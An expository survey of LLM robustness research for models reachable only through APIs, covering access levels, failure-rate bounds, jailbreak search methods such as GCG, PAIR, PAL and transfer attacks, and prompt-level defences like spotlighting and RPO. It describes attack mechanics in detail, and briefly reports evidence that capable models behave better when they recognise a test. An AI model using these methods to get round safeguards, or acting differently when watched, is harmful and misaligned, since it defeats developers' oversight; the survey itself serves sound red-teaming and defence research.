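# Robustness Research on Large Language Models Without Access to Their Internals

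## What an interface shows and what it hides

Robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps to its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to make it fail. For a large language model, a program that takes text and continues it, the intended behaviour includes following its user's instructions and declining to help with requests such as making a nerve agent. Academic researchers have mostly studied robustness on models whose internals they could inspect, but they can't inspect the strongest language models. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes how commercial providers run those models on their own machines and everyone else can only query them. Queries go through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a request and get a reply. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text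 as its only output.

A researcher who wants to study a closed model's internals can usually study a surrogate instead, an accessible model that stands in for the closed one, and hope that the findings carry over. Open-weight models can serve as surrogates because anyone can download their weights, the numbers set by training, and inspect any part of the model. These models are not far behind closed ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put their average lag since January at four months on its general index of capability, and in October its *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months for cyber capabilities. However, running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla report, the open model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for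 serving it lists 64 or more accelerator chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of Mozilla's chart.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher sends a closed model the question "How do I pick a lock?" The provider's software first cuts the text into tokens, groups of adjacent letters from a fixed vocabulary. (Dobriban's example is the word "encoded", which might become "en", "code" and "d".) It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that represents the token at the model's input. The embeddings go through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer below with its own weights and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. If the model has anything like a representation of "this user may be a burglar", it is in the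 activations, but a commercial API returns neither these nor the embeddings.

The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. Two versions of the lock question might draw the same refusal, with its first word having probability 0.99 for one version and 0.6 for the other. The text alone wouldn't show that the second version is much closer to working.

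Whether an outsider can see log-probabilities depends on the provider and the model. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface, lists them as an optional extra. But the API rejects requests for them with reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, according to an error message that a developer copied into the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return them, according to a reply in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

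The software then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can get a refusal one day and an answer the next, even if nothing else has changed. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. On some models, customers can no longer change this setting either. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires temperature to be 1.0 or left unset.

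Current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. This is ordinary sampled text that providers could return with no extra effort, but the large companies withhold it. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but on recent models the reasoning field is empty by default and comes with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens. OpenAI also offers its reasoning tokens in encrypted form.

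Finally, a refusal does not always come from the model the researcher meant to study. Claude Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains how a customer can have a declined request fall back to another model. The API labels the refusal, but an outside researcher is still testing the model and its classifiers together. A classifier may have blocked a prompt that the model would have answered, and the researcher cannot send the prompt to the model alone to find out.

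### Loss and gradient

A loss is a single number that measures how badly a model did. In training a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.69; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. An attacker can calculate the same loss for a reply they want, such as one that begins with "Sure, first insert the tension wrench". A lower loss then means the prompt is closer to success.

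The gradient is the list of numbers that measure how the loss would change if each input value, or each weight, changed slightly. One could work it out by changing each value slightly in turn, rerunning the model and noting the difference in loss. A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 81,920 input values, so this takes 81,920 reruns plus one baseline run.

A backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every input at once. This is possible because the loss is a single number, and the inputs affect it only through the layers in between. For example, a toy model might have three inputs, with h = 3a + 2b − c and a loss of h². With all three inputs at 1, h is 4 and the loss is 16. The backward pass starts at the loss, which changes at a rate of 8 per unit of h (the derivative of h² is 2h). It then multiplies 8 by each input's coefficient in h, which gives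 24 for a, 16 for b and −8 for c. The 8 has to be calculated only once, whether there are three inputs or a thousand. In a real model, the software repeats this step layer by layer, from the loss down to the embeddings, and each layer reuses the results from the layer above it. In total, this takes as much compute as a few ordinary runs, however many inputs there are.

But calculating the gradient requires the weights and the activations at every layer, which the API does not expose. An outsider also cannot estimate it by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect, because the interface takes tokens and not embeddings. A researcher can swap "lock" for "padlock" and compare the replies, but cannot move "lock" a hundredth of the way towards "padlock". Because tokens are discrete, the gradient is also less useful to attackers who have it. An attacker with the gradient of an image classifier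 can shift every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the error. On text, the gradient points to small changes that match no actual token, so the attacker has to use it as a hint about which swaps to try. Empirically, gradients are a less effective guide for attacks on text than for attacks on images.

### Levels of access

The most widely used terms for levels of model access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), whose title states its position in a dispute over what outside auditors need. Black-box access lets a user design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access covers a range of levels that add limited internal information, such as token probabilities, input embeddings or selected activations. White-box access gives the user full access to the model, including its weights, activations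 and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

They add two categories to these older ones. De facto white-box access lets a user run any white-box procedure on the model indirectly, for example through a special research API, without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers material other than the model itself, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still sorts the evidence in a robustness audit by black-, white- and outside-the-box access.

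The table follows Casper and colleagues' table matching techniques to types of access. The last column shows outside information alone, but in practice an auditor would combine it with the access in one of the other columns.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and manual attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
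| Transfer attacks (found on one model, tried on another) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-free automated attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-based attacks, and hybrids with other methods | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks on the activations themselves | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internals compute) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
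| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of methods, data and source code; tests that complement the developer's own | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

The columns for de facto white-box and white-box access differ only in the theft row. The two are equivalent for research, at least on paper, which is why so many proposals for deeper access aim at de facto white-box access.

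Papers disagree about what belongs in the grey-box column. Casper and colleagues fill it in for one common case, a user who sees token probabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and fine-tuning where the user also chooses the loss function as white-box. It also counts some attacks on activations as grey-box. The disagreement matters in practice because companies have sold fine-tuning through APIs to customers who had no access to gradients.

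Their black-box level also includes access that ordinary customers don't have: querying the model before release, reading its raw reasoning, switching off the safety classifiers, and sampling from a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. So when two audits both report black-box access, one may have tested the model alone and the other the model with every filter around it.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views, to show how activations can help someone who only wants to know how a model behaves. A black-box tester can write prompts from a conservative and from a liberal, compare the answers, and find no difference, but the next pair of prompts may still show one. With activations, the tester can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user is present. If no classifier can, the model lacks the information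 it would need to pander. It is hard to get this kind of evidence of absence from queries alone. The evidence is limited, though, because a classifier may fail simply because it is poor, and a successful one shows only that the information is present, not that the model acts on it.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes bias audits that shift a model's activations in the direction of a concept and check whether its predictions change. The method often indicated substantial bias where the ordinary input-output test showed little. To confirm that the bias was real, the researchers used a second black-box test that altered the inputs differently. The white-box method found the bias first, but a black-box test could also detect it with the right changes to the inputs.

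### Average case and worst case

Suppose a tester collects 3,000 prompts, independently drawn from the traffic a model gets, and the model handles every one correctly. Let *p* be the true failure rate on prompts of that kind. The chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, and solving for it gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

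or about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.) Had the true rate been 0.2%, a clean sheet would have come up roughly once in 400 attempts. This is an example of what Dobriban calls inference for a binomial parameter, and it needs nothing but queries. No knowledge of the internals would make the bound more valid.

The result is decent but limited. The prompts must be independent, so thirty rewordings of each of a hundred questions don't count as 3,000 prompts. A failure rate of 0.1% would still be consistent with the test, and at that rate a service that answers a million such prompts a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

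The larger limit is that the bound applies only to prompts of the kind the tester sampled. A model could behave perfectly unless the prompt contains one particular string of ten tokens, in which case it does whatever the user asks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of that length, so the tester will not find the right one by sampling ordinary traffic, even with 3 billion prompts. The 0.1% bound would still be true of this model, but an attacker who has the string would succeed every time.

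Let *f(x)* be the probability that the model fails on prompt *x*. Average-case robustness concerns the mean of *f(x)* when *x* is drawn from some distribution of prompts. Worst-case robustness concerns the maximum of *f(x)* over all the prompts an attacker could send. In the example, the mean is below 0.001 and the maximum is 1. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries to a black box guarantees nothing without further assumptions. The 0.1% figure depends on future prompts resembling current ones, and an adversary deliberately chooses prompts that differ.

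Statistical safeguards added from outside the model rely on the same assumption. Dobriban describes a rule for when a system should decline to answer. The system scores each reply for risk, using any scoring method, and declines when the score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 950th lowest score from 999 representative prompts keeps the expected share of declined prompts at or below 5%, because a new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The proof holds for any model, but it requires the new prompt to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. A prompt built to score low while doing harm doesn't meet that requirement.

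A model's own behaviour can also differ between testing and use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. If so, the 3,000 clean results show how the model behaves when tested, and even the average-case figure may not carry over to deployment.

Two kinds of worst case come up often with language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model against its user's wishes. The classic remedy is adversarial training, a min-max problem in which one procedure searches for the inputs that maximize the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum loss.

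Both halves of that game are easier with access to the weights, and the second is impossible without some way to change them. A researcher with only the API can still ask how much queries alone can reveal about a model's failures, including those no ordinary prompt would reach. The researcher can also ask how much anyone can do to make a model more robust when they control only the input text and what happens to the output.

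## Finding inputs that break a model, with and without gradients

Most automated attacks on language models search through candidate prompts for one that gets the model to comply with a request it refuses. The attacker needs some way to tell which candidate came closest to working, and the level of access affects how much they learn from each run of the model. An attacker with the weights can score every possible one-token change to a prompt in one calculation, while one with only log-probabilities can score one prompt per query. An attacker who sees only text gets a reply, usually a refusal, and has to work out from its wording what to try next.

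### Ranking every swap at once

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the user's request alone and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which it then improves one token at a time. The aim is a suffix after which the model starts its reply by agreeing, with words such as "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". If *x* is the request plus the suffix, the loss is

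L(x) = −log p(agreeing opening | x).

An opening that repeats the request is a better target than a full set of instructions or the single word "Sure". Many different sets of instructions would do, and the attacker would have to commit to one. "Sure" is too easy a target, because a suffix that changes the subject to telling a joke also makes it likely. With an opening that repeats the request, the model has begun to comply and will probably carry on.

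To get a gradient over tokens, the software treats each position in the suffix as a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token now in place and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding table gives the embedding. The loss therefore depends smoothly on the numbers in the list, even though only lists with a single 1 correspond to real text. Write gᵢ[v] for the derivative of the loss with respect to the number for token *v* at position *i*. Replacing token *a* with token *v* takes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

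gᵢ[v] − gᵢ[a].

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2.56 million possible swaps, and a single backward pass gives the estimate for all of them.

A swap is a large change, so the estimates are rough, and GCG uses the ranking only to make a shortlist. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, giving 5,120 candidate swaps, and picks 512 of them at random. It runs the model on each to get the exact loss, then makes the best swap. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 evaluations, compared with 1.28 billion if it tested every possible swap at every step.

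The testing mattered as much as the gradient. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open model, output 100 exact harmful strings, and GCG succeeded on 88. Two earlier gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on none, and an older relative of GCG called AutoPrompt succeeded on 25. AutoPrompt also uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and tests the same number of them, but at each step it picks one position in advance. GCG instead considers all 20 positions, which more than tripled the success rate.

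### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker without access to the weights can try to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Researchers first did this with image classifiers. *ZOO* (Chen, 2017) attacked classifiers using only their input images and output confidence scores. The name is short for zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time by a small amount and measures the change in the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the full gradient by nudging each value up and down would take 301,056 queries.

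*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a cheaper approach, which nudges all the values at once in random directions. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the formula for the estimate, which amounts to

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. Each uᵢ is a random direction, made of *d* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The step size is σ, and *m* is the number of directions, so the estimate takes 2*m* queries. The difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Multiplying this slope by uᵢ gives a vector that is longer when the loss changes more steeply in that direction.

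The formula also shows why the method suffers in high dimensions. For a small σ, each term is close to (uᵢ·g)uᵢ, where *g* is the true gradient. The mean of such a term is exactly *g*, so the estimate is right on average. But the expected squared length of one term is (d + 2)|g|², which means that it misses *g* by an expected squared error of (d + 1)|g|². Averaging *m* independent terms divides this by *m*:

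expected squared error = ((d + 1) / m) × |g|².

A random direction has one component along the gradient and *d* − 1 components perpendicular to it, and the formula multiplies all of them by the same slope. For the earlier 20-token prompt, where *d* = 81,920, using 1,000 directions gives a squared error about 82 times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing the typical error to half the gradient's length takes about 328,000 directions, or 655,000 queries, to replace a single backward pass.

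Attacks on images can work with very rough gradient estimates. Each step is tiny, so the attack can take many of them, and the random errors partly cancel while the progress adds up. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that query attacks on image classifiers can force a chosen wrong label nearly 100% of the time, using a few thousand queries.

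A text-only API blocks this method in two ways. The attacker can't send x + σu, because the interface accepts only whole tokens. The attacker also can't observe L, because the API returns a sampled reply rather than the probability of the reply the attacker wants. The attacker could estimate that probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the model complies. This works if the model complies one time in ten. If it complies one time in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 replies will contain no successes nine times out of ten, and the attacker can't tell whether the prompt is getting closer to working. A model that accepts images removes only the first obstacle, because the attacker can adjust pixel values but still gets text back.

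### Defences that only spoil the gradient

Having the gradient can also mislead researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and broke seven. Some defences make standard gradient attacks fail without removing the inputs that fool the classifier, an effect the paper calls obfuscated gradients.

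*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can obscure a model's gradient. It can shatter the gradient with a step that has no useful derivative. It can randomize the input or the network, so that the gradient changes from run to run. Or it can chain so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before processing the image. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow and fails, and the evaluator records the classifier as robust. But an image whose pixels have moved by a full brightness level may still fool it, and an attacker who can only send queries will see the score change if their steps are wide enough to cross a level. This attacker gets a more accurate measure of the classifier's robustness despite having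 less access. A failed gradient attack is evidence of robustness only if the evaluator has some reason to think the gradient was informative.

### Search guided by log-probabilities

Hayase and colleagues noticed that each GCG step first uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, then measures the loss of each one. Only the shortlisting requires the model's weights. If an API returns log-probabilities, the attacker can measure the loss remotely but needs another way to choose candidates.

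Measuring the probability that a reply starts with "Sure" was difficult because OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, and "Sure" is rarely among them when a model is about to refuse. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) got around this with a setting that let customers add a constant to any token's score. Suppose the most likely first word is "I", with probability 0.9. The attacker adds 10 to the score of "Sure" and finds that it is now twice as likely as "I". Adding 10 multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the original ratio was 2 to 22,000. The original probability of "Sure" was therefore about 0.00008, or one in 12,000, and measuring it took two queries. OpenAI blocked this trick in March 2024.

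Sitawarin and colleagues' proxy-guided attack (PAL) uses an open model as a surrogate to shortlist candidates. It picks 128 candidates using the surrogate's gradients, then sends the target only the 32 with the lowest loss on the surrogate. To save money, it stops querying the target about a candidate as soon as the reply departs from the desired opening. A successful jailbreak of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.88 on average. GCG needs gradients that the API doesn't provide, but even with them, its 256,000 queries would have cost about $18.

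Hayase and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output 574 exact harmful strings, which is harder than getting general compliance. They budgeted one dollar per string and used a base model with no safety training as the surrogate. They succeeded on 86% of the strings, spending at most 20 cents on each. The starting point mattered a lot. Filling the suffix with copies of the target string solved 28% of cases before any search, but when they started from random tokens, the attack worked on only 2 of the first 20 strings. They took this as a sign that attacks on text were still weak, because the starting point barely matters for attacks on images.

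An attacker can also try random changes to the prompt without using a surrogate. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a prompt template by hand and added a 25-token suffix. Their search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of "Sure" as the first word of the response. The search runs for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts. With some tailoring to each model, they jailbroke Llama-2-Chat in three sizes, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and GPT-4o on all 50 of their test requests, as judged by GPT-4.

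That 100% reflects more than random search. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on every request without any search. On the Llama models, the key step was to start the search for harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easy one. Andriushchenko and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, meaning designed around the particular model's weaknesses. Claude models returned no log-probabilities, but Anthropic's API then let users write the start of the model's reply (a prefill), so the researchers wrote the agreeing opening themselves.

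They also broke R2D2, an open model that its developers had adversarially trained against GCG. Their attack used no gradients and had a 100% success rate, compared with 61% for the best earlier attack, which was tested on a different set of requests. As with the image defences of 2018, resistance to a gradient attack was little evidence of resistance to other attacks.

### Search by a model that sees only replies

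*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which one language model attacks another using only text prompts and replies. The attacking model gets a goal and instructions on persuasion, such as appealing to authority or setting up a role-play. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge program classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, writes a possible explanation for the failure, and tries again. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations per request, each at most three rounds long, so the target received at most 90 queries per request.

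On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, and its successful attacks took ten queries on average. GCG succeeded on 56%, with 256,000 evaluations per request. PAIR also broke GPT-4 on 48% of requests and Gemini Pro on 73%. GCG couldn't run on either model.

The apparent 25,000-fold gap somewhat overstates the difference. GCG's figure is a fixed budget, spent even if an earlier suffix would have worked, while PAIR's is an average over successes. Each GCG evaluation is also a single pass through the model, whereas each PAIR query requires the target to generate up to 150 tokens and the attacking model to generate a good deal more. The gap is still large, probably because the attacking model starts with useful information about what persuades a language model, and when a refusal includes reasons, it can revise its prompt to get around them. GCG starts without that information and relies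 entirely on the loss to guide its search.

PAIR rarely succeeded against some models, with success rates of 4% on Llama-2-7B, 3% on Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% on Claude 2.1. Sitawarin and colleagues object that such a search can only find prompts that the attacking model would write, while a real attacker can use any tokens. They warn that evaluators who rely on weak attacks will overrate a model's safety. The choice of judge may also have lowered the measured success rates. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it rarely raised false alarms, but in their check it missed 47% of the replies that human annotators counted as jailbreaks.

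*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) drops the refinement. The attacker gives the reply they want from the target to a model that can generate matching prompts, then draws samples. If α is the chance that one sample works, the chance that at least one of *N* independent samples works is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. At α = 0.01, 299 samples give a 95% chance of success. At α = 0.000001, it takes about three million. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how much the generator's likely prompts overlap with the prompts that break the target, which the attacker usually can't know in advance.

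### Transfer from surrogate models

A transfer attack gets no feedback from the target during the search. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco for 25 requests at once. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests, and counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. Success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why its weaknesses resembled those of OpenAI's models more than Claude's.

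Further optimization on the surrogate can make an attack transfer less well. In the same study, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The suffixes had started to fit quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco that the targets didn't share. An attacker without feedback from the target can't tell when this happens.

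A model can be a poor surrogate even for another model in the same family. Hayase and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna was a poor surrogate for attacks on the 13-billion version, though the 13-billion version was a good one for the 33-billion. For exact strings, pure transfer scored zero in all four pairs of models they tried. The surrogate was useful for suggesting candidates only when they could check those candidates on the target. When they took candidates from the 13-billion model and measured the loss on the 7-billion target, they got 38.8%.

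Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer more evenly. In a comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 57% of the time, but only 4% of the time on GPT-4 and on Gemini. PAIR prompts from Vicuna scored 52%, 27% and 25%. (They used a later GPT-4 than Zou and colleagues and a different judge, so the two GPT-4 figures for GCG don't contradict each other.)

Recent evidence on transfer is more limited. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tried to change the grades that models gave to other models' answers. The attack, an evolutionary search through an ordinary interface, transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time. But the open models were systematically more vulnerable than the proprietary ones, so the rate is probably lower for transfer from an open model to a proprietary one.

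### How well open models stand in for closed ones

A researcher who studies a surrogate wants its overall robustness to resemble the closed model's, whether or not individual prompts carry over. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this resemblance more directly than most in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). In a version since updated with newer models, they ran the same 16 black-box attacks with the same 100 harmful requests on six models behind APIs and five open models that they ran themselves. The API models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and the open models mostly had 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models are grouped by access rather than licence, so DeepSeek-V3 is in the API group although its weights are public.

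The main result favours surrogates. On average, the attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 20.4% of cases for the API group and 21.2% for the open group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

But the attacks also sometimes stopped a model from giving a harmful answer that it had given to the plain request. This happened in 4.2% of cases for the API group and 20.3% for the open group. Many of the attacks disguise the request as code, reversed words or pictures made of characters, which a small model may fail to decode. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but to an average of only 24.8% under attack. The second figure alone would make the model look fairly robust, when it was mostly failing to decode the requests.

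The API models also started from a lower rate, giving harmful answers to 10.3% of the requests without any attack, compared with 36.0% for the open models. Under attack, some answers became harmful and others stopped being harmful, resulting in overall rates of 26.5% for the API models and 36.8% for the open ones. Hong and colleagues don't attribute the difference to access, because the API models are also larger and have different safety training and surrounding software.

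Although the two groups' averages match, the rate of newly harmful answers varied widely within each, from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 36.8% for DeepSeek-V3 among the API models, and from 8.7% to 35.9% among the open models. The strongest attacks also differed between the groups. GPTFUZZER, a search method that has a language model rewrite known jailbreak templates, was the strongest of the 16 attacks on every open model, but among the API models it was the strongest only on GPT-5.2. CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code, was the strongest on three of the other API models. A researcher who chose the strongest attack on open models would therefore usually have missed the strongest one for an API model.

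An open model of this size is reasonable to use for developing an attack or finding out why one works, but not for measuring how robust a particular closed model is. A larger open model would probably fail less often at decoding, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

### Are black-box attacks just slower?

Some black-box attacks are, by construction, inefficient versions of white-box ones. The random-direction formula estimates the gradient that a backward pass computes, and the attacks by Hayase and colleagues and by Sitawarin and colleagues are GCG with one part replaced. The table shows how many queries the different approaches need.

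| Attack | What the attacker reads from the target | Queries or evaluations per request | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (Zou and colleagues) | gradient and loss | 256,000 | 56% on Llama-2-7B |
| Random search (Sitawarin and colleagues) | log-probabilities | up to 25,000 | 26% on Llama-2-7B |
| Random search with a hand-written template (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | log-probability of the first word | up to 10,000 per restart | 100% on Llama-2-7B |
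| PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | replies | up to 90 | 88% on Vicuna-13B, 4% on Llama-2-7B |
| Transfer of GCG suffixes (Zou and colleagues) | whether the finished prompt worked | up to 4 | 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 2.1% on Claude 2 |

The success rates aren't comparable from row to row. Zou and colleagues got 56% with GCG on Llama-2-7B. Chao and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model, with the same budget of 256,000 evaluations, and got 2%, but they used different requests and a different judge. A gap between two papers therefore isn't good evidence of how much gradients help.

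It is better to compare methods within one study. Hayase and colleagues changed GCG's search rule so that it first tries one random replacement at each position, then concentrates its tests on the position where the loss falls most. With gradients, this halved the number of queries needed on Vicuna-7B. When they then removed the gradient and drew replacements completely at random, the attack still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. These results suggest that the gradient saved perhaps a third of the queries, less than the better search rule saved.

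Sitawarin and colleagues found a bigger gap on Llama-2-7B, which was known for resisting attacks. Their improved white-box version of GCG succeeded on 80% of requests according to the paper's introduction, or 94% according to its abstract. Search guided by a surrogate's gradients reached 48%, and random search reached 26%. Random search had about a tenth of the queries that standard GCG uses, so the smaller budget explains some of the gap. Still, we would expect this ordering if gradients matter more on models that are harder to break, where good swaps are rarer and random guessing wastes more queries.

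Both studies concern attacks that adjust individual tokens to lower a loss. PAIR instead searches among fluent prompts and uses the meaning of the replies, and on Vicuna it beat GCG with a tiny fraction of the queries. Hong and colleagues found that GPTFUZZER averaged 84.6% on the open models they tested and GCG only 8.2%, but the 8.2% isn't a fair measure of gradient attacks. Their settings list a batch size of 1 for GCG, where the original used 512, which would leave about 500 tests per request instead of 256,000. The strongest white-box attack in their study reached 72.2% using the model's output scores, not its gradients.

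An attacker with the weights can run both PAIR and GCG, so extra access never makes the best available attack weaker. But an evaluator with the weights who runs only gradient attacks can miss failures that someone with an ordinary account would find. In later, larger tests, search methods and human attackers often beat gradient attacks on text.

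## Defences added from outside a model, and the October 2025 test of twelve defences

A company that builds a product on a closed model can't retrain it, but it controls the text that goes in and what happens to the text that comes out. Suppose a small firm sells an email assistant that runs on someone else's model, and an email in a customer's inbox contains an instruction to forward everything to a stranger. With only an ordinary API account, the firm can reword its own instructions, change how the email appears in the prompt, filter the model's input or output, or run the same request several times and compare the replies.

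Papers that propose such defences have often reported attack success rates near zero. Most of these papers tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Changing the prompt

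The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues recount that when GPT-3.5 was new, developers added lines such as "browsing: disable" to their prompts, and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Later defences try to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from text it should only read.

Spotlighting, described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), does this by marking the untrusted text. In the simplest version, the firm puts special symbols before and after the email and tells the model what they mean. An attacker who guesses the closing symbol could write it into the email and make the text after it look trusted. A stronger version, datamarking, replaces every space in the email with a symbol, so "please forward this" might become "please^forward^this". The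 firm explains the marking in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tells the model not to follow any orders in marked text.

Google tried a variant that inserts a marker into emails at fixed intervals. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, while the model could still summarise the email about as well. The marker was meant to help the model separate data from instructions. If it works by garbling the command instead, the model hasn't learned to make that separation, and an attacker can look for a wording that survives the garbling. The marking roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text, but that text is usually a small part of the prompt.

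Prompt Sandwiching is simpler still. The firm repeats the user's request after the email, so that the model reads the real task last.

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) has a computer write the protective text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, essentially turn GCG around. They add 20 tokens to a harmful request and search for the tokens that make a refusal as likely as possible. If *s* is the protective suffix and *A(x)* is request *x* after a jailbreak, the loss is

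L(s) = −log p(refusal | A(x) + s).

Every 50 steps, the procedure tries several jailbreaks against the current suffix and keeps the one that works best. Between these updates, it improves the suffix with GCG-style token swaps. This is a min-max problem like adversarial training, except that the defender adjusts 20 tokens of text instead of the model's weights.

Zhou and colleagues computed the gradients on an open model, Llama-2-7B, then copied the finished suffix into prompts for closed models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 6% on GPT-3.5. So a defence developed on an open model can transfer to closed ones, as attacks can.

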